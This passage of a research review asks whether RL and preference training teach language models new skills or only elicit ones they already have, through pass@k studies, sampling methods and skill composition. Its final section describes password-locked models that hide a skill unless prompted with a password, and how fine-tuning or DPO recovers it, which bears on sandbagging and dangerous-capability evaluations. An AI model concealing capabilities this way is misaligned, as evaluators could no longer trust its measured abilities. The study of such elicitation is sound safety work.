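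A new sampler's benefit over ordinary sampling also depends heavily on the test set-up. With ordinary sampling, Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.8% on MATH500 in Karan and Du's experiment, but 35.9% in Zhou and colleagues' and 39.0% in a third. At low temperature, it scored 62.8%, 62.3% and 63.1% in the same three experiments. Low-temperature sampling is therefore a much more stable baseline for judging new samplers.

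The third of these experiments comes from Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), who argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that the samplers don't reach their target distribution. At α = 4, Karan and Du's method accepts or rejects a rewrite based almost entirely on whether it is more probable, and soon gets stuck. In one run of *Power-SMC* with 64 partial answers, the final set had only six distinct beginnings.

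A cruder search scored nearly as well as *Power-SMC* on MATH500, at 70.0% compared with 70.6%. Talwar and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. Generating several complete answers and choosing the one with the highest average token probability scored 67.2%. Zhou and colleagues found a clearer advantage for their sampler. Using about the same number of tokens, it beat the best of several low-temperature answers in five of six comparisons.

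Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the sharpened distribution more closely. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B improved on its low-temperature score, from 75.4% to 78.4% on MATH500 and from 35.1% to 41.0% on GPQA, but the base version collapsed into very short answers. Exact sharpening favours short outputs because every extra token lowers an output's total probability, and the base model had no strong tendency to write full solutions that would offset this. The samplers avoid this failure partly because they match the sharpened distribution inaccurately. Their success therefore shows that searching among probable outputs helps, but it does not show that successful training produces the sharpened distribution.

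### A partial failure to replicate

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a much smaller benefit from Karan and Du's sampler. They trained three base models with GRPO on mathematics problems and applied the sampler to the untuned versions. On MATH500, the sampler recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from training.

Part of the difference comes from the baseline. Zhang and colleagues sampled the untuned models at a temperature of 0.6, so their starting scores already included some of the benefit of a lower temperature. The choice of model probably matters too. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the sampler raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 76.0% to 78.5%, and Zhou and colleagues found a similar rise over low-temperature sampling, from 77.3% to 79.5%. But the two Qwen2.5 models in Karan and Du's experiment gained 6 to 8 points over low-temperature sampling.

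The sampler did worse on AIME. Switching from ordinary sampling to the power sampler changed Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 10.0% to 9.6% on the 2024 problems and from 9.6% to 13.8% on the 2025 problems. The GRPO model scored about 23% on both. The sampler also increased the share of responses without a final answer from 12% to 22%, and the share ending in repetition from 7% to 13%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a sampler that favours probable outputs can produce more of it.

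This failure doesn't show that GRPO taught the model to solve new problems. With 256 ordinary samples per problem, the untuned model solved 61.6% of 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 at least once, and the GRPO model 61.4%. Some successes may be lucky guesses, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. But the untuned model evidently reached many correct answers that the power sampler failed to find efficiently.

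Zhang and colleagues ran the two models side by side to find where the gain came from. They used the GRPO model's token whenever the models' top choices for the next token differed, and otherwise sampled from the untuned model as usual. The GRPO model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy on the 120 problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of the gain from training.

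Four per cent of a long answer is still many tokens. In the 38 successful answers that the researchers examined closely, the GRPO model supplied about 250 tokens per answer. Three quarters of its textual changes were ordinary rewording, so we can't tell how many of them mattered.

The GRPO model's choice of tokens mattered. Every combined answer began with "Alright", and forcing the untuned model to start with this word raised its accuracy to 13.2% without further help. When the untuned model also used its own top token wherever the two models disagreed, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate how the GRPO model checks its work, lowered accuracy to 4.5%. The untuned model could write nearly all of a good solution, but it needed information from training about what to write at certain points.

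### Prompts and opening words

A prompt can also make an untuned model behave more like a tuned one. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) found that base models and their tuned versions agreed on the most probable token at most positions. It then gave the base models a prompt containing examples of good answers, which considerably narrowed the gap with the tuned versions. The examples were the same for every question, so they could show the model how to answer but not supply the knowledge each question needed.

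Agreement at most positions is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of any text is easy to predict and even models of very different ability will often agree. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, changing only 4% of the tokens nearly doubled the model's accuracy.

The first few tokens of a response strongly affect how well some models reason. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, looked for an opening that improves a base model's reasoning. They listed 20 openings the model was likely to write, sampled answers to 30 problems after each, and chose the opening whose answers agreed most often, without using the correct answers.

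For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening was a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay". Supplying these two tokens raised its MATH500 score from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. It also clearly improved the model's HumanEval score. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised the MATH500 score from 72% to 87% but made little difference on HumanEval. The researchers found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B.

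The researchers traced the effect to Olmo's mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data. In that data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples began with "Okay". The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data and repeated a shortened version of mid-training. When its answers were started with "Chicken", the resulting model scored 37.2% on MATH500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained the same way on unedited data. Olmo therefore had little need to learn step-by-step reasoning from reinforcement learning, because mid-training had already trained it on examples. Other base models may have been trained on far fewer such examples.

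### The superficial alignment hypothesis

These results relate to an older claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis. *LIMA* (2023) proposed that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that fine-tuning teaches the model which formats to use with people. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning, and *LIMA* used only 1,000 prompts and responses.

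However, format and ability are hard to separate. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that many of the changes from tuning affect words that organise an answer, especially near the start. For example, starting an answer with "To find" leads the model to work through the problem in order. The longer, more structured answer is more likely to be correct, so a change that looks purely stylistic can raise a benchmark score.

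*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) challenges the claim that a small set of examples is enough. Improvements in format levelled off after about 100 fine-tuning examples, but accuracy on mathematics and multi-step reasoning kept rising as more were added. Fine-tuned models could also learn facts from after their pretraining data ended and use them in later tasks. These new facts are clearer evidence of teaching than the rising accuracy, which may only show that thousands of examples are better than a hundred at making an existing ability reliable.

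*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how short a program can be and still reach a given score on a task, if the program can use the model. With pretrained models, strong performance was possible but often required a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough. By this measure, pretraining makes the performance possible, and post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it. But a program of several gigabytes can itself contain a lot of knowledge, so we shouldn't assume that everything it achieves was already in the model.

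### What a match can establish

If an untuned model matches a tuned one through better sampling, it could already perform at that level when given the extra samples. This is strong evidence that the tuned model's score did not require new abilities, but it doesn't show that training worked the same way as the sampler. In Karan and Du's experiment, the sampler and GRPO reached similar MATH500 scores with one answer per problem, but GRPO's outputs were less varied and it solved fewer problems when both had many samples per problem.

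We need further evidence to show that tuning and different sampling improve accuracy in the same way. Wang and colleagues found some for Olmo-3-7B. In their runs, reinforcement learning increased the probability of the useful opening from 0.14 to 0.65, and the tuned and untuned models' predictions differed most at the first two tokens. When the untuned model continued from the tuned model's openings, it reached about the same accuracy as the tuned model. For Qwen3-4B-Base, however, Zhang and colleagues recovered only 35% of the gain by supplying the opening.

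The untuned model also has to achieve the match without outside help. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that repeated sampling makes a correct answer more likely to appear among the outputs, but something still has to pick it out. If a user generates 16 programs and keeps one that passes the unit tests, the choice can carry up to four bits of information about that problem. A tuned model that answers once has no such information. Best-of-n with a verifier can therefore show that the untuned model can write a solution, but not that it could recognise the solution itself. Power sampling avoids this objection because it relies only on the model's own probabilities.

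A direct test for preference optimisation would apply these samplers and prompts to the SFT model that a DPO run started from, then compare its results with the DPO model's on the same problems. The temperature would be tuned separately for each model.

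## Reinforcement learning on checked answers, and tasks the starting model fails

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is closely related to preference optimisation, and researchers have tested whether it teaches models anything new far more thoroughly than they have for preference optimisation. On standard mathematics and code benchmarks, RLVR mostly makes models more reliable. When both models get hundreds of attempts per problem, the starting model usually solves about as many problems as the trained one, and often more. But on some tasks that the starting model almost always fails, reinforcement learning has produced skills that did not appear in thousands of the starting model's samples.

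### How RLVR relates to preference optimisation

GRPO, the most common RLVR method in these studies, compares a group of answers to the same problem. Each answer gets a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the algorithm turns this into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight answers is correct, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38.

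This resembles DPO on on-policy pairs, because both methods compare the model's own answers to the same problem. The main difference is that GRPO draws fresh answers throughout training, while DPO normally relies on fixed pairs. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that fixed pairs do not adapt as the model changes. With fresh samples, a solution that was too rare to appear at the start can appear later, once training on other problems has made it more likely. RLVR therefore has more opportunity than a single round of DPO to move beyond the starting model's usual solutions. If RLVR adds nothing new on a task, DPO on the model's own pairs probably won't either, but RLVR's success on a task doesn't show that DPO would also succeed.

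Both methods have trouble when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong. In GRPO, all the rewards then equal the mean, so every advantage is zero. In DPO, there is no correct answer to use as the preferred one.

RLVR provides most of the evidence because its tasks have automatic checks. These checks can evaluate large numbers of outputs without a person reading each one (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*). Researchers can use the same checks to score hundreds of samples per problem before and after training.

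### The base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the comparison that most later work responds to. For mathematics, they compared the base models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They tested the models on benchmarks including GSM8K, MATH, AIME 2024, and Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level problems in mathematics and science.

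They sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, drawing 128 samples per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the small competition sets. The prompts contained no worked examples, which probably put the base models at a disadvantage, since base models often format their answers badly without them.

The trained models did better with one or a few samples, but the base models overtook them as the number of samples rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, with 128 samples per problem, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 24 more of the 272 problems than its trained version, a lead of about 9 percentage points. Two models trained with other recipes did much better than their base models on AIME 2024 with few samples, but the base models eventually overtook them too.

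Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
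| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain at pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. On Omni-MATH, the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. However, after 150 steps, the trained model was slightly ahead of the base model at pass@256 on MATH500, and so were models trained with three of the five other algorithms on the Omni-MATH test problems. Coverage seems to have stayed about the same with short training and fallen with longer training.

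Using the same temperature for both models explains only part of the gap. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its next-token probabilities were as spread out as the base model's, which took a temperature of 0.9 on one benchmark. With many samples per problem, the trained model then solved slightly more problems than before, but still fewer than the base model.

For code, both starting models had already been fine-tuned. One was an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and the other was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had learned from a larger reasoning model. The results on LiveCodeBench followed the same pattern as in mathematics. For one part of the benchmark, the paper lists the problems the smaller model solved before and after RLVR. It solved 23 before and 20 after, and only one of those 20 was a problem it had not solved before. Lucky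 guesses are a much smaller concern in code than in mathematics. However, these results show only what RLVR added after other fine-tuning.

Yue and colleagues suggest that pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can find. A model can produce an enormous number of possible texts, and pretraining makes familiar ones more likely. Attempts that differ greatly from these usually fail, so reinforcement learning makes them even less likely. Drawing 32 answers per problem during reinforcement learning instead of 8 improved pass@128, which fits this explanation, but the base model still scored higher.

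### Were the solutions already there?

On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which were among those 23. These counts don't show whether the two models solved the shared problems in the same way.

Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A lower value means the text is more predictable to the model. For each of two AIME problems, they sampled 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the trained model, then calculated the perplexity of these answers under the base model. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers. They conclude that the base model could readily have written them.

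This evidence is weak because it covers only two problems and because averaging over tokens can hide a decisive step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution contains one crucial token that the base model would choose once in a million tries. The solution's perplexity would be only 1.4% higher than if that token were almost certain, yet the base model would practically never write the solution.

A manual check of the reasoning is more informative. For the GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, the researchers read every response that reached the correct answer. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. They did the same for AIME 2024 after removing problems whose answers were easy to guess. The base model had valid reasoning on five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model on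 four of six.

However, judging validity is difficult. The paper prints as correct one of the base model's answers, which the researchers picked from 2,048 samples, to a problem about a town of 900 residents. The problem gives the number who own each of four items and the numbers who own exactly two and exactly three, and asks how many own all four. The answer's final calculation uses a valid formula, but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is correct. The base model evidently knew the method but reached the right result by luck.

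Distillation, by contrast, produced a model that solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of samples tested. That model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. The test can therefore detect an increase in coverage when training brings in solutions from outside. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's abilities limit RLVR but not distillation.

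### Gains hidden by losses

A model's total coverage can fall even if it gains new abilities, because it may start solving some problems while it stops solving a larger number of others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard RLVR should lower pass@256 whether or not the model learns anything new. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 is practically 100%. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can concentrate probability on fewer solutions and make rare solutions to other problems disappear.

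They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, on the MATH training problems for 20 epochs. By the end, 64% of the training went to problems that the model already solved in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16% at the start. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

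The base model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of 976 test problems. The fully trained model solved 38 of these at least once, but it failed on 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved. Overall, it solved 114 fewer problems than the base model.

Some of these changes must be due to chance. If a problem's true success rate is the same for both models and only one of their 512 combined answers is correct, that answer is equally likely to come from either model. If five are correct, all five will come from the trained model about 3% of the time. Of the 38 newly solved problems, 17 had at least two correct answers, but only three had five or more. The base model had solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times, so the evidence for losses is stronger than the evidence for gains. Even a real gain may be elicitation, because the base model could fail all 256 attempts and still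 have a true success rate of up to about 1.2%.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the model only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks used for the comparison. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from such problems, but this version gives each wrong answer a reward of −1. Training makes those answers less likely and shifts probability to other answers, some of which may be correct.

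Many of the problems the model seemed unable to solve were probably within its reach. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing eight attempts in a row. A model with a 50% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts will fail all of the first eight 98% of the time. Much of the improvement could therefore come from making rare solutions more common.

The paper's final method gives most weight to problems the model rarely solves and skips those it solves in at least half its attempts. It raised pass@1 on all four benchmarks and kept pass@256 at or just above the base model's level on three. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems. A basic reinforcement learning method lowered pass@256 on all four benchmarks, by 3 to 10 points. As with α-DPG, protecting rare solutions during training prevented most of the loss in pass@256.

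Formatting affects these results too. Chen, Zheng and colleagues accepted an answer if any boxed expression in it was correct, and this rule raised the base model's scores on every benchmark. They think some of the early gains from RLVR come from learning to present answers in the expected form.

### Extra help and longer training

A curriculum can help a model with problems it can't yet solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first measure how many attempts, up to 256, a model needs to solve each training problem. They choose ten problems that it solves only after many attempts and ten just beyond its reach. A teacher model writes solutions to these 20 problems, and the model trains on the solutions with SFT before moving on to GRPO. The researchers repeat this cycle three times.

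Across five starting models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain may not come from reinforcement learning alone, because the starting models could have learned new methods from the teacher's solutions.

The starting scores also look too low. Qwen2.5-7B solved only 17.7% of MATH500 with one sample, about half the rate Yue and colleagues measured. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from a strong reasoning model, solved only 15.2%. If many answers failed because they were cut off or badly formatted, the teacher's examples may have helped mainly by showing the models how to finish and format their answers.

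Training for longer may also help. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning can uncover strategies that base models cannot reach even with extensive sampling. Differences in the tasks may explain why Yue and colleagues found instead that coverage fell as training went on. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) write in *RL Grokking Recipe* that the gains in *ProRL* came on tasks where the base model did poorly, in particular puzzles that arrange letters in two dimensions. On ordinary mathematics benchmarks, base models can already solve most problems within a few hundred attempts, so training has little room to raise coverage and more room to lower it. As with the dice puzzles described earlier, whether a strategy counts as new also depends on how many samples the base model is allowed.

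These experiments mostly involve small models. In late 2026, much stronger systems from OpenAI and Anthropic proved several long-open conjectures, but the proofs alone don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. To find out, researchers would have to give the base models the same tools and number of attempts.

### Scoring the quality of images

The starting model does not catch up on every kind of task. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied models that write a short analysis of an image and then rate its technical quality. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to match people's average ratings. They measured success by the rank correlation between the model's scores and the human ratings across a whole test set, where 1 means that both put the images in the same order.

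Each model scored every image 512 times, giving 512 complete sets of scores. The starting model's best set was worse than a typical set from the trained model.

This test is harder for the starting model than pass@k, which counts the best answer to each problem separately. Here, one complete set of scores has to be good on all the images at once. Random errors on individual images largely cancel out over a whole set, so all 512 sets perform about the same. Li and colleagues therefore also averaged many of the starting model's scores for each image, which removes most of the random error. On test images from the same dataset as the training images, the trained model was still well ahead, so training seems to have taught it something about the human ratings that averaging the starting model's scores could not recover. On other datasets, the starting model's averaged scores often matched or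 beat a single set from the trained model, so much of the gain there came from making the scores less noisy.

Training may not have taught the models to reason better about image quality. The researchers replaced each written analysis with one about a different image and asked the model for a score. For the 7-billion-parameter starting model, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.05. For one of the trained models, it fell only from 0.93 to 0.92, so that model's scores depended very little on the written analysis. In another experiment, the researchers added text that correlated with the ratings but was unrelated to image quality, and the models learned to use it. Better results can therefore come from learning regularities in a dataset instead of a general skill.

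### Combining simple skills

Some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning can go beyond elicitation comes from tasks that combine simple steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, trained models on single steps and tested them on longer problems. They invented four systems of calculation that were unlikely to appear in pretraining data. One, loosely based on the rotors of the Enigma cipher machine, uses groups of three letters. To combine two groups, the model adds the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z, so combining ACZ with BBC gives BDB.

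The researchers used GRPO to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, some of them instruction-tuned, on problems with one such operation. The test problems required two to five operations.

Suppose a model gets each step right 30% of the time and the steps are independent. It will solve a five-step problem in 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of attempts. If training on single steps raises the success rate per step to 70%, it will solve the problem in 16.8% of attempts, about 69 times as often. This is a practical example of the shared-weights effect described earlier.

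The results broadly fit this account. The starting models had failed 128 times in a row on some test problems. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these problems in at least an eighth of their attempts, with an average success rate of about 60%. The success rate on a whole problem also correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96. However, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some individual steps they had previously done well.

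Part of the improvement may have come from the models first learning the notation or the expected form of the answer. The average reward started near zero even on the single-step training problems and then rose sharply.

Results like these make it hard to separate elicitation from teaching. A model with a success rate of 0.24% has a 27% chance of solving a problem within 128 attempts and a 91% chance within 1,000, so whether it already had the capability depends on how many attempts are allowed. On problems with more steps, such as the earlier twenty-step example, the model often gets each step right before training, but even 10,000 attempts would probably not produce a complete solution. Training then elicits each step, but it also makes possible a complete solution that was previously out of reach.

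Reliable steps are not always enough, though. *OMEGA* (2025) describes models that learned separate mathematical skills through reinforcement learning, often reaching more than 69% accuracy on each. In almost all cases, these gains did not carry over to problems that needed both skills. If combining two skills only meant getting each one right, we would expect an accuracy of about 48% or more (0.69 × 0.69). The models must have lacked something else, such as knowing when to use each skill or how to pass a result from one to the other. Their accuracy also stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

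Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills. In their tasks, a model must predict the result of transforming a string of characters. The model first learns individual transformations through fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for applying them, including one after another, as in f(g(x)). Yuan and colleagues count the ability to combine transformations as a new skill because the model acquires it by putting together skills it already has.

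*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less encouraging result, using chains of small algebra problems in which each result feeds into the next. When the SFT data included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five. When the data contained only single problems, reinforcement learning on the longer chains brought no improvement, although the model had all the necessary skills. The paper notes the conflict with Yuan and colleagues and suggests that in its own setting, the model had to see some combined examples first. If so, SFT taught the model to combine skills, and reinforcement learning extended this to longer chains.

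Training on combined problems often improves performance on harder combinations too. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two mathematics problems so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. After reinforcement learning on these pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 73.7% on chains of three problems, compared with 46.4% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. Models of three other sizes also did better with the pairs. These are average success rates over eight samples, so they don't show whether the starting models could already solve the longer chains occasionally. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but that training only on individual skills may not be enough for a model to combine them.

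*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examined the structure of solutions in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and build expressions with structures they had not seen. They learned balanced expressions, such as (8 − 3) × (5 + 1), before deeply nested ones. They still struggled when the nesting was on the right, as in 8 − (5 − (3 − 1)). This suggests they had learned to reuse parts of solutions, but not equally well in every arrangement.

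It is usually hard to know what a model saw in pretraining. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this problem by pretraining a small network on a known set of rules for rewriting symbols. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only correct final answers. The trained network solved new problems that the pretrained one rarely solved, even with many more samples. Fine-tuning the network on its own correct answers helped at first but soon levelled off. Because the pretrained network occasionally solved some of these problems, the result is clearer evidence of a large increase in reliability than of an entirely new ability.

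### A puzzle with no initial successes

Sun and colleagues tested a task that their starting model never solved. They based it on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They replaced the game's diagrams with a new programming notation and invented their own puzzles, so no solutions could have appeared in the pretraining data. In the main experiment, the model had to write a program that recognised tapes containing a particular sequence of colours.

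The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had already gone through post-training. It failed all 128 attempts on each of 100 test puzzles. These 12,800 failures are consistent with an average success rate of up to about 0.023%.

At each training step, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles. When only programs that passed every test earned a reward, GRPO made no progress because nearly all rewards were zero. The researchers therefore gave partial credit for the share of tests a program passed. Suppose four programs pass 2, 4, 4 and 6 of ten tests. A pass/fail reward gives all four zero, so there is nothing to learn from. Partial credit gives rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, and therefore advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training can then favour the program that passes the most tests, even though all four fail.

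With partial credit alone, progress stopped after about 100 steps, and fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. A program can pass many tests without containing the key idea, so raising the average score doesn't necessarily lead to a complete solution.

The researchers then trained the partly trained model further with the pass/fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs were fully correct. But the model wrote 768 programs per step, so even a 0.1% success rate would have produced about 350 correct programs in that time. These rare successes had a strong effect because when only one program in a group of 16 is correct, it gets an advantage of 3.9, while each failure gets −0.26. The success rate then rose suddenly, and the final model solved almost every test puzzle.

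With a limit of 128 samples per puzzle, this clearly counts as teaching. If the starting model's success rate was at the upper limit of 0.023%, even 10,000 samples per puzzle would have produced only two or three correct programs on average. Nobody showed the model a correct program, so the new information came from the tests. The result fits Li and Liu's argument that reinforcement learning creates capabilities mainly when it can reward intermediate progress. The starting model could already write programs that were partly right, and training built on these until the model could write complete solutions.

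The new skill may be fairly narrow. The training and test puzzles came from the same family, so the model could have learned one general design and adapted it to each sequence of colours. Sun and colleagues saw similar sudden improvements with other models and kinds of problem. Models they trained to write programs that simulate bouncing balls could handle some harder cases and new combinations of familiar features, though they did worse as the tasks became more complex. These models mostly failed when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach.

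Preference optimisation could also use partial credit, by pairing two failing programs and preferring the one that passes more tests. But the model in this experiment found complete solutions only after hundreds of updates, each using newly written programs. Pairs collected from the starting model for a single round of DPO would have contained no complete solutions, so developers would probably need to collect new pairs repeatedly as the model improved.

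## Models with deliberately hidden skills, and measures of how much training adds

In the experiments described so far, nobody knew for certain what the starting model could do, so repeated failures could mean that a skill was missing or just hard to elicit. Researchers can remove this doubt by deliberately hiding a skill in a model and then trying to recover it. Very little training is usually enough to recover the skill, sometimes a single worked example, and it often returns on topics the training didn't cover. Other researchers have tried to measure how much training adds to ordinary models by counting the parameters, examples or bits of information it needs. Their results mostly suggest that training elicits existing capabilities when large models improve at mathematics. However, they designed these measures for other kinds of training, and applying them to preference pairs is not straightforward.

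### Locking a skill behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Each locked model learned to imitate a strong model on prompts with the password and a weak model on prompts without it. For mathematics, the locked and strong models came from the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the weak model was Pythia-1B.

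The usual password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which appeared before and after the problem. Most of the prompts with weak answers contained a different sentence, such as a remark about swordfish, so the model had to learn the exact password. The password gives no help with the problem, so a model that solves problems with it and fails without it must already have the skill.

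Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the capability itself. For translating French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not.

This definition can conflict with one based on a sampling budget. Without the password, a locked model imitates Pythia-1B and might fail a hard problem 10,000 times out of 10,000. By the sampling definition, recovering the skill would count as teaching, even though the researchers know the model already had it. The budget would also have to specify the prompt, as in the DRY-SFT experiment, but an outside evaluator wouldn't know the password.

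### Recovery from a few demonstrations

The researchers then tried to recover the skills without the password. They tested programming, MATH problems, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On the three tasks with longer answers, SFT on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer gives the model little information and is easy to memorise.

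Poor demonstrations limited how much of the hidden skill the models recovered, however many demonstrations were used. After training on answers from Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of some real safety tests. For example, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

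Recovery also spread to other topics. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and a model locked on both programming and mathematics could recover both skills after training on one. Recovery often spread even when each subject had its own password, although results varied between MMLU subjects. A demonstration in one subject contains almost none of the knowledge needed for another, so this spread is strong evidence that training released a skill the model already had. By contrast, learning some of the arbitrary medical identifiers described earlier hardly helped with identifiers outside the training data.

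The experiment also contains a rough comparison with a model that lacked the skill. The researchers made the weak model for MATH by training Pythia-1B to imitate the strong model on a tenth of the problems, or about 1,250. It was still very bad at MATH, whereas the locked model needed about one demonstration to recover most of its performance. But Pythia-1B is much smaller than the locked model, which may explain some of the difference. A better control would be a model of the same size as the locked one that had never learned the skill.

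### Recovery from preferences alone

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock the models without any demonstrations, using only a check on which answers were good. This is the most direct test of preference optimisation on a skill that researchers know the model has. They ran 12 rounds of DPO. In each round, the locked model wrote two answers to each of about 1,100 problems without the password, and the researchers trained it on the pairs whose scores differed. They also tried expert iteration, in which the model writes 640 answers, trains on the best 64 with SFT, and repeats the process.

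Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code explanations, but only when the weak model was good enough. They did worse on MATH, because a model imitating Pythia-1B rarely wrote a correct solution. When the locked model imitated a source of random tokens, it produced nothing useful to reward.

The weak model matters so much because its accuracy determines how many preference pairs DPO can use. A pair is usable only if exactly one of its two answers is correct, which has probability 2p(1 − p) if each answer is correct with probability p. With p = 20% on every problem, 1,100 problems give about 350 usable pairs. With p = 1% they give about 22, and with p = 0.01% they will probably give none, which leaves DPO on the model's own answers with nothing to train on even though the model has the skill in full. We therefore can't conclude that a model lacks a skill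 because on-policy DPO fails to improve it.

SFT on a few demonstrations of middling quality, followed by reinforcement learning, often reached high performance in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. The demonstrations only had to be good enough for the model to sometimes answer correctly.

### Harder locks

Fine-tuning often makes only shallow changes, so a lock added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to break. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on a toy task, applying a sequence of simple functions to four digits. When locked, a network left the digits unchanged for half of the 32 functions. Networks that had the lock from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as networks that received it later, but still few overall.

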